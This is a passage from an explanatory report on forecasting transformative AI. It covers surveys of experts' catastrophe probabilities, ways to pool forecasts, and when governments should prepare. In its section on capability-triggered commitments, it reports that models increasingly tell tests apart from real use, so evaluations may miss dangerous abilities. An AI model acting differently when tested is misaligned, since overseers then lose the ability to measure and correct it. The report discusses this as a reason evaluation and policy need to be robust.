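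Shared errors also make it hard to say how badly the 2022 tournament's forecasters did. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about one in 32,000. If the outcomes were as closely linked as those probabilities allow, the chance would be 2.3%, or about one in 43. All four depended on the general pace of AI progress, so the right figure is probably much nearer one in 43, and the poor forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

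Only a forecaster's uncertainty about their own estimate can allow for an error that all the forecasters share. A forecaster who thinks the whole field may have misjudged the pace of progress can widen their range, but a panel of people with narrow ranges will look well informed whenever they agree. The linear pool recommended earlier for planning includes each forecaster's uncertainty, but it also inherits any overconfidence they all share.

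### From benchmarks to transformative AI

The benchmark misses show that many forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they are weaker evidence about whose date for transformative AI is right. In the survey for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 forecast the research benchmarks slightly more accurately than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risks.

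AI can also reach a benchmark's target without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In a LEAP report published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had already explained why many superforecasters thought an early win would mean little. Their reasons were that many of the questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment, and that with new systems entering every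 two weeks, one may eventually win by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this argument, but the respondents gave these reasons before the result was known.

Mathematics raises a similar doubt, because a computer can check a proof but can't check a business strategy or a nurse's bedside manner in the same way. Researchers also seem to have misjudged the order of events. ESPAI's 2023 round put a 50% chance of HLMI, which would include doing mathematics better than people, at 2047. The round a year later gave a median date of 2054 for AI solving a Millennium-type problem. The comparison is rough, because the two dates come from different samples and summarize the answers differently, but it suggests that researchers expected such a problem to be one of the last things AI would manage. AI solved one while still unable to do many ordinary jobs, so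 the achievement is a poor guide to how much AI still can't do.

Revenue is better evidence that the forecasting errors matter outside the laboratory, since customers pay for what they find useful. The people who underestimated it by nearly half were more inclined than most to expect rapid progress. Still, $30 billion or even $100 billion a year is small compared with the American economy, and revenue could grow several times more before the effect on GDP became obvious.

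The forecasts we can score so far are also a biased sample. By 2026, we can know that a median of 2054 was too late, but we can't yet know that it was too early. Among milestones with distant forecast dates, those already resolved are the ones that came early, so a list of them will make forecasters seem to underestimate the pace of progress even if they have no bias. The questions with a fixed date don't have this problem. Forecasters also expected too little progress on these questions, on average, but their errors were far smaller than 28 years.

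### Shifting the median and widening the range

Past forecasting errors are a reason to move the median if they consistently run in one direction, and to widen the range if they run in both. Since 2021, forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast capabilities would advance, but the founders of AI overestimated the pace of progress. The recent errors also span only a few years, so they count as a single episode.

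The correction to the median should be smaller than the benchmark error. Suppose a forecaster expects a wait of 24 years, half of it for AI to become capable enough and half for robots, factories and institutions to catch up. If capabilities turn out to be improving twice as fast as expected, the first 12 years shrink to 6 and the other 12 stay the same, so the wait is 18 years. The wait halves only if faster AI progress speeds up everything else as well.

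The next table shows how different corrections change a lognormal forecast with a median wait of 24 years and a standard deviation of 1 in logs.

| Correction | Chance within 5 years | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6.7 years | 24 years | 86 years |
| The wait is certainly half as long | 19% | 3.3 years | 12 years | 43 years |
| Equal chances of half, the same and double | 9% | 5.5 years | 24 years | 105 years |
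| 50% chance of half, 30% the same, 20% double | 12% | 4.6 years | 19 years | 85 years |

The last row fits the evidence best. The recent misses suggest that the wait is probably shorter, but progress could still stall or take decades to change the economy. The median moves five years earlier and the 90% date hardly moves, so the range becomes wider in proportion to the median. The chance within five years doubles. The exact weights are a judgment, and someone who trusts benchmarks more could reasonably give the first possibility 70%.

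Forecasters who have already corrected for the misses should not do so again. Todd identified both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterward, and in November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. LEAP's AGI median of 2050 is a better candidate for correction. The panel gave that median in the same survey in which it underestimated METR's time horizon, months before AI solved its first Millennium problem.

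## Optimism about outcomes and the chance of catastrophe

Experts give their forecasts of AI's effects on people as probabilities, such as a 5% chance of disaster. A spread of probabilities means something different from a spread of forecast years.

A forecaster who is unsure when an event will happen can give a wide range of dates, but a forecast of whether it will happen is a single probability that already includes the forecaster's doubt. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should answer 5%, and so should someone who is sure it is 5%. The first person may change their answer more when new evidence arrives, but until then both have the same reason to prepare. If survey answers range from 1% to 50%, the range shows only how much the respondents disagree.

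### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Of the 2,704 people who answered, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Across all respondents, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

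A researcher can consistently believe that good outcomes are more likely than bad ones and that catastrophe is possible. For example, they might give 15% to an extremely good outcome, 45% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 15% to a bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one, meaning something like extinction. The two good categories then total 60%, three times the total for the two bad ones.

Multiplying the two published shares shows that about 33% of all respondents were optimists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Since 58% of all respondents gave it at least that chance, optimists made up more than half of that group. Among pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

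The 5% median is an estimate of the risk if HLMI is built, with no time limit on when the harm occurs. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist would therefore put the overall risk lower.

Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The share was 51% among those asked about humans failing to control AI and 47% among those asked about AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered each question, so the four-point gap could be chance. Either way, differences of a few percentage points between such surveys are weak evidence that opinions differ.

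The median estimate of the risk of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median alone doesn't show that the researchers became somewhat less pessimistic as a group between the last two surveys. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, even though the group's forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

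### Experts, superforecasters and the public in 2026

LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked about a shorter period and a single country. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were more optimistic than the public about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but not about every kind of effect:

| Share who expect AI to | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
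|---|---|---|---|
| Have a somewhat or very positive effect overall | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The next survey, from May 19 to June 10, covered risks. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. The groups rank in the same order on optimism, so the most hopeful group also thought such an event most likely. One explanation is that people who expect AI to be powerful and widely used expect more of both benefits and accidents. Expecting such an event is also consistent with optimism about AI overall. Aviation has killed far more than 50 people, and most people would still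 call its overall effect good.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much larger disaster, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasters gave one answer for slow AI progress up to 2030 and another for rapid progress, using scenarios like those described earlier. The experts' median probabilities were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
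|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk of catastrophe by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to be a catastrophe, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

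These figures connect the two kinds of optimism. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, as LEAP's median economist did in February, and applies the slow-progress figures otherwise. The overall risk is then 3.6% by 2100 and about 0.26% by 2030. Rapid progress accounts for more than half of the 2100 risk and three quarters of the 2030 risk. The calculation probably understates the risk somewhat, because it treats moderate progress as slow.

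The institute also calculated how much of the total catastrophic risk in each forecast came from AI. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Experts linked speed to political harm as well. In the rapid case, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

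The published catastrophe forecasts are all medians, and the report does not show how much the experts' answers differed. This omission matters more for small probabilities than for most dates.

### A median of 1% and a mean of 5.9%

Suppose nine forecasters give a disaster a 1% chance and the tenth forecaster gives it 50%. The median is 1%, but the mean is (9 × 1% + 50%) / 10, or 5.9%, so a government that uses the mean will prepare for a risk nearly six times as large as the median.

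The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by its cost. If this one would cost $10 trillion, each of the nine forecasters expects a loss of $100 billion, and the tenth expects a loss of $5 trillion. A government that considers all ten equally credible should give each view a weight of one tenth:

expected loss = (9 × $100 billion + $5 trillion) / 10 = $590 billion

The expected loss is the mean probability multiplied by the cost. Using the median instead gives only $100 billion. If a $300 billion program would certainly prevent the disaster, the government should buy it, even though nine of the ten forecasters would reject it on their own figures. The median would be the same whether the tenth forecaster's figure was 2% or 100%.

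Averaging the probabilities this way applies the same linear pool to a single event, so one forecaster in ten can move the mean by at most ten percentage points.

One objection to using the mean is that a few extreme answers still dominate it. In the example, the tenth forecaster accounts for 85% of the mean. If the other nine lowered their answers from 1% to one in a million, the mean would fall only to 5.0%. The 50% also may not be a considered estimate, because people sometimes write it to mean that they have no idea. The geometric mean of odds reduces the outlier's influence and gives 1.6%, which would make the program a bad purchase.

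Changing the averaging rule hides the real question, which is whether the tenth forecaster deserves equal weight. If that forecaster's weight is w and the other nine share the rest, then:

overall probability = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 1%

The program pays for itself when this reaches 3%, which requires a w of 4.1%. The government should therefore reject the program only if it has reason to give the tenth forecaster less than 4.1% of the weight, compared with 10% under equal weighting. Evidence that the forecaster misread the question or has a poor record on similar questions could justify such a low weight. The other nine forecasters' disagreement is a weaker reason, especially if they all rely on the same argument.

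### Extinction estimates that differ by factors of ten

Answers in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament differed far more than those in the example. As noted earlier, the median probability given for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Grace and colleagues also list medians of 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk. The groups were small, so even their medians are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%.

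Individual answers spanned more than five orders of magnitude. Among superforecasters and specialists who gave a figure above zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Another seven people answered exactly zero.

The highest answers account for nearly all of the spread that matters for expected loss. If the lowest twentieth of those answers rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the mean would rise by only 0.005 percentage points. The highest twentieth, at 37% or more, would by themselves put the mean at 1.85% or higher, almost five times the superforecasters' median. How seriously to take those few people therefore matters much more than whether a skeptic's figure should be one in a thousand or one in a million.

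The same problem arises in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, where the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in one camp and 0.12% among the skeptics. Someone who thinks the skeptics are 90% likely to have the better estimate should still put the risk at about 2.1%, nearly 18 times the skeptics' figure. To put it below 1%, they would have to be more than 95% sure that the skeptics are right.

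### Optimists who want more time

An optimist can also favor slower development. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 90% chance of turning out well and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If two more years of safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe to 4%, the researcher may think the delay worthwhile, since most of the benefits would still arrive.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current speed and 39% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI systems. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers and offered them different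 choices, so the contrast is only weak evidence that opinion has shifted. We also can't infer how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is from their preference for slowing down.

Most Americans hold a similar view. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

Some people who build frontier systems express both hope and concern. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate pause. A statement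 like this shows that many employees share a concern, but not what proportion do, because those who disagree don't sign.

### Whether AI experts are selected for optimism

Surveys of AI researchers could overstate optimism even if every researcher replied, because people who think AI will probably end in disaster have a good reason not to enter the field.

Some evidence fits this idea. According to Tech Brew (2025), a survey of AI researchers found that those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. LEAP's experts were also more optimistic than the public. But superforecasters, who were not chosen for any connection with AI, were even more optimistic, so careers in AI can't fully explain the gap between experts and the public.

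If worried researchers steadily left the field, senior researchers should be less worried than junior ones. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers assigned to an extremely bad outcome. This is some evidence against such departures, but little evidence about whether worried people avoid joining the field.

Other groups probably include a disproportionate number of people who were already worried. Respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, and in the 2022 tournament the specialists in existential risk had the highest median. People who already consider a danger serious are more likely to study it, although studying it may also reveal reasons to worry. People who are willing to spend months forecasting the end of humanity may also be unusually open to the possibility.

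The best-known warnings also come from people who work on AI safety. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes AI safety pioneer Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. These are informed opinions, but they are not a representative sample of what AI developers believe.

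Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. The essay's main target is a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk is right that no record of past cases supports the figure, and readers should treat it as a judgment. But the judgment still has a definite meaning, which small changes can distort. For example, Shendruk restates the forecast as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be only about 4% over the first four.

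A survey's wording also affects how worried researchers seem. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats did not dominate their answers. This is compatible with ESPAI's results, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something much more likely. In ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

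Selection can also occur when people decide whether to answer a survey. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the ESPAI results, Christiano considered what would follow if researchers worried about risk were three times as likely to respond as the others. If s is the share of respondents who hold a view and k is how many times as likely they were to respond, then:

share among all researchers = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

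Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If s is 40% and k is 3, the true share is about 18%. If optimists had instead been twice as likely to respond, the same formula would lower the share who thought good outcomes more likely than bad from 68% to about 52%.

The participation checks described earlier found no sign of a bias this large, but they could not measure the opinions of people who never replied. Even if Christiano's threefold difference were real, nearly one researcher in five would still put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Their answers alone would make the mean estimate at least 1.8%.

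## What a wide forecast means for when governments should prepare

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord describes two mistakes policymakers make when an expert gives them a wide forecast. Some pick whichever date in the range suits them and plan only for that date. Others put off acting until the range narrows.

Ord compares the first mistake to that of a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts consider a quiet year credible too, so the mayor carries on as if there will be no eruption. A minister who hears "anywhere from a year to a century" and plans as if transformative AI will take thirty years to arrive is making the same mistake.

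The second mistake is to wait for the experts to agree. Waiting sometimes works, but Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events arrive, when governments will have time for only the bluntest responses. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the disagreement may persist until how AI develops settles it.

Waiting may do little to reduce the uncertainty. Averaging the probabilities of the three experts from the pooling example, whose medians are 5, 20 and 80 years, gives a 19.5% chance of transformative AI within 5 years and an 80% range of about 3 to 145 years. Suppose five years pass without it, and the experts learn nothing else. The early expert's forecast now deserves less weight, but a government that waited still faces a pooled chance of 18% over the next five years, and the 80% range for the remaining wait has widened to about 2.5 to 165 years.

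### What an early start is worth

An early start makes no difference if AI arrives before the measure could be ready, or after a postponed version would have been ready anyway. It pays off only if AI arrives between those two dates. The decision rule is therefore:

net value of acting now = P × L − C

Here P is the probability that AI arrives after the early version of the measure would be ready but before the later version would be. L is the loss the measure would avoid, and C is the extra cost of acting now instead of later. C includes the interest on money spent sooner and the mistakes a government makes because it knows less. If F is the cumulative curve, P is F at the later date minus F at the earlier date.

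Suppose the arrival of transformative AI brings a 5% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and a measure would cut that chance to 4%. The expected loss the measure would prevent, L, is then 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. This figure is only an illustration, because forecasters disagree widely about such risks.

An emergency plan for AI-driven attacks on the power grid might be ready in one year if the government began now, or in five if it waited four years. A team of technical specialists for a regulator might be ready in five years if training began now, or in ten if the government waited five. The next table gives P for both measures, using the three experts' forecasts.

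| Pooling rule | Emergency plan: AI arrives in years 1 to 5 | Specialists: AI arrives in years 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| Median | 8.1% | 16.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.9% | 15.2% |
| Mean of years | 2.6% | 7.9% |

If L is $100 billion, starting the emergency plan now is worth $17.7 billion under the linear pool, which averages the probabilities, but only $8.1 billion under the median curve. If starting now costs an extra $12 billion, it is worthwhile under the linear pool but not under the median curve. With the specialists' forecasts, it is worthwhile under both.

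The pooling rule matters so much for the quick measure because the early expert gives a 45% chance to years 1 to 5, while the middle expert, whose curve is also the median curve, gives only 8%. For years 5 to 10, the early expert gives 26%, the middle expert 16% and the late expert 2%, so their average is close to the middle expert's figure. Averaging the experts' years instead of their probabilities still gives a much lower result, because the late expert shifts the whole curve later.

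The same subtraction works on published forecasts. ESPAI's 2023 curve gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and 20% by 2031, which implies a 10% chance that having a measure ready in 2027 instead of 2031 would matter. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, for AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2030. That implies a 40% chance that being ready in 2027 instead of 2030 would matter.

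Under the linear pool, the specialists have a 19.5% chance of being too late even if their training begins today, and a 34% chance if the government waits five years. Sarma and colleagues note that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. A government that begins a slow measure may therefore also want a quick stopgap.

Most early preparation will also look unnecessary afterward, even when it was sensible. If P is 17.7%, having the emergency plan four years sooner makes no difference in more than four cases out of five. People accept this when they buy fire insurance, but a government can defend the spending more easily if it explains the odds beforehand.

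### When waiting has a value of its own

It can be worth waiting to learn more before making a decision that is hard to reverse. *Metis AI* (2026) summarizes the classic argument for this by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. When a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the freedom to choose differently later has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. A calculation that treats the choice as now or never leaves this value out.

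Suppose a new rule costs $20 billion to introduce and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it would avoid a $100 billion loss if AI arrives after the rule takes effect. The government could have the rule in force in one year, or it could wait four years to learn whether the rule works and have it in force by year 5 only if it does. Waiting saves $20 billion half the time, or $10 billion on average. The expected loss from waiting is half of P × $100 billion, because starting early helps only if the rule works. That loss is $8.9 billion under the linear pool and $4.1 billion under the median curve. Both are less than $10 billion, so waiting is better under either forecast.

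If the government could recover half of the $20 billion by repealing a useless rule, the average saving from waiting would fall to $5 billion. Acting immediately would then be better under the linear pool, while waiting would still be better under the median curve. Being able to recover part of a rule's cost by repealing it can therefore change whether the rule is worth introducing now.

Damage from AI may be irreversible too, which is a reason to act sooner. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) analyzes the same conflict in climate policy, where governments learn more each year but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is worth more when learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

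Governments will probably learn only slowly when transformative AI will arrive, but they could learn much faster which tests and rules work. Learning what works is the better reason to wait, and it requires experiments. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which concerns businesses adopting AI, points out that a firm that simply waits stays flexible but learns nothing about using AI. A pilot lets the firm learn while keeping the later choice open. A government could likewise run a small program for testing AI models before it decides whether to require licenses. The program is worthwhile only if its results could change that decision.

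### Hedging toward early dates

Hedging against early arrival, as Ord recommends, means preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. A simple model shows how much more this might be. Suppose a government divides its budget between preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival, and each doubling of the money for either one brings the same extra benefit. The best share for early arrival is then:

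early share = p × v / (p × v + (1 − p) × w)

Here p is the probability of early arrival, and v and w measure how much preparation matters if AI arrives early or late. If early arrival has a 20% chance and preparation matters twice as much in that case, the best share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third. If preparation mattered equally in both cases, the share would be 20%.

People who prepare for early arrival as a hedge can end up neglecting later dates. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society prepare too little for early dates, but that people who already work on AI risk may prepare for little else. Their plans often depend on today's companies, technology and politicians. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main source of chips, and high unemployment may have made much stricter regulation popular. Ord therefore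 advises people to consider policies that could not succeed today, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please those now in power.

Late arrival would also leave time for projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. If a project is worthless once AI has arrived, one that needs t years keeps a share 1 − F(t) of its expected value, where F(t) is the probability that AI arrives within t years. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and gives a one in five chance that AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Under the three experts' linear pool, a ten-year project keeps 66%, so it would need to be only about 22% more valuable than a five-year project to make up for the longer wait.

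When someone's best option would take five to ten years, Ord guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, a long project that has since succeeded. Many governments now seek help from people in the field. Other long projects may finish too late. Ord also notes that direct work on AI safety and governance has extra value now, because few people do it compared with the number likely to do so later. This is sometimes a stronger argument against a long project than the chance that AI arrives first.

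### Commitments that depend on what AI can do

A government can also tie a measure to AI's abilities instead of a date. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to take a specific step if tests show that AI has reached a certain level of ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several companies also added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies could do this without knowing in advance when tests would produce that result.

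The trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready. If the measured ability doubles every d months and the response takes m months, the trigger should be below the dangerous level by a factor of:

safety margin = 2^(m / d)

Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Suppose a government considers AI dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person 100 hours. At that rate, task length grows about 3.3-fold in a year, so the trigger for a response that takes one year should be about 30 hours. Task length grows about 380-fold in five years, so the trigger for a five-year response should be about 16 minutes. AI passed that level long ago, so the government would have to begin the five-year response immediately. Governments can therefore use triggers for quick measures but have to rely on forecasts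 for slow ones.

Faster AI progress can use up the extra time governments allow for preparing. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete with about 50% success rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At this pace, a trigger set to give a year's notice under slower progress would give only about five months.

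Tests can also miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some abilities appear suddenly. Tests can overstate ability too, because a model can score highly on a programming test without being able to build working software. Most of the industry's safety commitments are voluntary, so a company may not take the step it promised.

### Measures that help whatever the date

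Some measures would be worth having even if transformative AI never arrived. Taking them early has little or no net cost, so C is close to zero and the exact value of P hardly matters. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate and monitor AI, because these are useful in many futures.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for such measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They list "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Similarly, companies could screen orders for synthetic biology products, which would make biological attacks harder whether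 or not the attackers use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which uses licenses, export controls or bans on openly downloadable models to try to limit who can obtain powerful AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. By that estimate, restrictions can delay access by only a few months, and a society that relies on them has no other defense when they fail. When self-spreading computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, people built safer browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and rewarded researchers who reported flaws, rather than restricting access to computers.

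A few months can still matter, because defenders could use them to fix software before attackers get the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that delaying access may help in the short run. They also acknowledge that resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government does not do well. Resilience is also of little use against a disaster too large for anyone to recover from.

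The value of some resilience measures also depends on how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor favor competition among AI companies, including open model releases, but accept that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Someone who gives early superintelligence a substantial chance should treat these measures separately from whistleblower protection, which is useful whether or not superintelligence comes early.

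### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners can also compare policies without agreeing how likely each future is. Researchers call this decision making under deep uncertainty. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a 2019 textbook on it by Marchau and colleagues and a method from the research organization RAND called robust decision making. Planners test each policy in many possible futures, find where it fails, and look for one that does acceptably well in all of them.

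One way to compare the policies is by regret, which is how much more a policy costs in a particular future than the best policy for that future would have. The invented figures below give the total cost, spending plus damage, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | AI within 5 years | AI in 5 to 20 years | AI after 20 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Modest program | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
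| Crash program | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If AI arrives within 5 years, the crash program is the best choice at $40 billion, and waiting would cost $60 billion more, which is its regret. The modest program has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected cost under both ways of pooling the three experts' forecasts, at about $18 billion with the linear pool and $13 billion with the median curve, so a government with these choices would not need to decide which pooling rule is right.

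Because minimizing the largest regret ignores probabilities, it can favor an option with a higher expected cost. A government that gave an 80% chance to the last column and 10% to each of the others would expect to pay $12 billion if it waited and $14 billion for the modest program, but this method would still lead it to choose the modest program. The result also depends on which futures the planners include. If they left out arrival within 5 years, waiting and the modest program would tie.

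Writers on AI policy have drawn similar lessons. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for regulations that would work under several paths of AI progress. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have enough resources to act early and expand their response, and that they adjust it quickly as conditions change. That flexibility would also limit the harm if acting early turned out to be a mistake.

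### False alarms

Preparing for something that does not happen can do harm beyond the money spent. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which it feared criminals would use to hide their communications. It imposed export controls, proposed giving itself access to private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and government decisions later removed these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. A government that considers only the disaster it hopes to prevent will underestimate C.

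Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a restriction needs stronger justification when it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. By this standard, a government can fund better hospital cybersecurity on a weaker forecast than it would need to ban an AI model.

False alarms also damage the credibility of later warnings. Ord expects some people to dismiss concerns about AI if 2027 passes without the events in *AI 2027*, even though the scenario never presented that year as certain. A minister who justifies a law by saying that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 could face the same problem in 2031. The minister would be safer saying that it has, for example, a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and that the law will probably turn out not to have been urgent.

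### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

In another essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar past events or a reliable model. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers can calculate how often large asteroids strike. Forecasters have neither a record nor a reliable model for extinction caused by AI, so their estimates are personal judgments.

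A good forecasting record does not solve this problem, because someone could exaggerate the probability of rare disasters enormously and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. A judge would need around 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, or around a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government owes people a reason they can examine before it limits their freedom, and an unexplained guess does not provide one.

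This objection damages L more than P. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because forecasters can build a relevant track record, and they would use such forecasts for less drastic decisions, such as preparing for economic disruption. They warn that definitions can still mislead. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

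A government that declines to use any probability still has to decide when to prepare, though. In the earlier example, starting the emergency plan now costs an extra $12 billion and could avoid a $100 billion loss, so a government that postpones it is acting as if P were below 12%. Officials can make this threshold explicit by dividing C by L, then ask whether P is likely to be higher.

If the early start cost an extra $1 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and all four pooling rules put P above it, which is a fairly secure reason to act. But if the estimate of L were ten times too high, the threshold would be 10%, and only the linear pool would put P above it. When reasonable changes to the estimates reverse the answer, the calculation cannot settle whether to act early, and the objections to drastic measures carry more weight.

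Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that the policies should also help on balance if the risk is high. The second test matters because a policy can be harmless when the risk is low and still do almost nothing when it is high.

### How official reports use the range

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. They combine trends and expert forecasts with four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and conclude that governments need contingency plans for several of the four. They do not reduce the range to one arrival date, and they deliberately recommend no policies.

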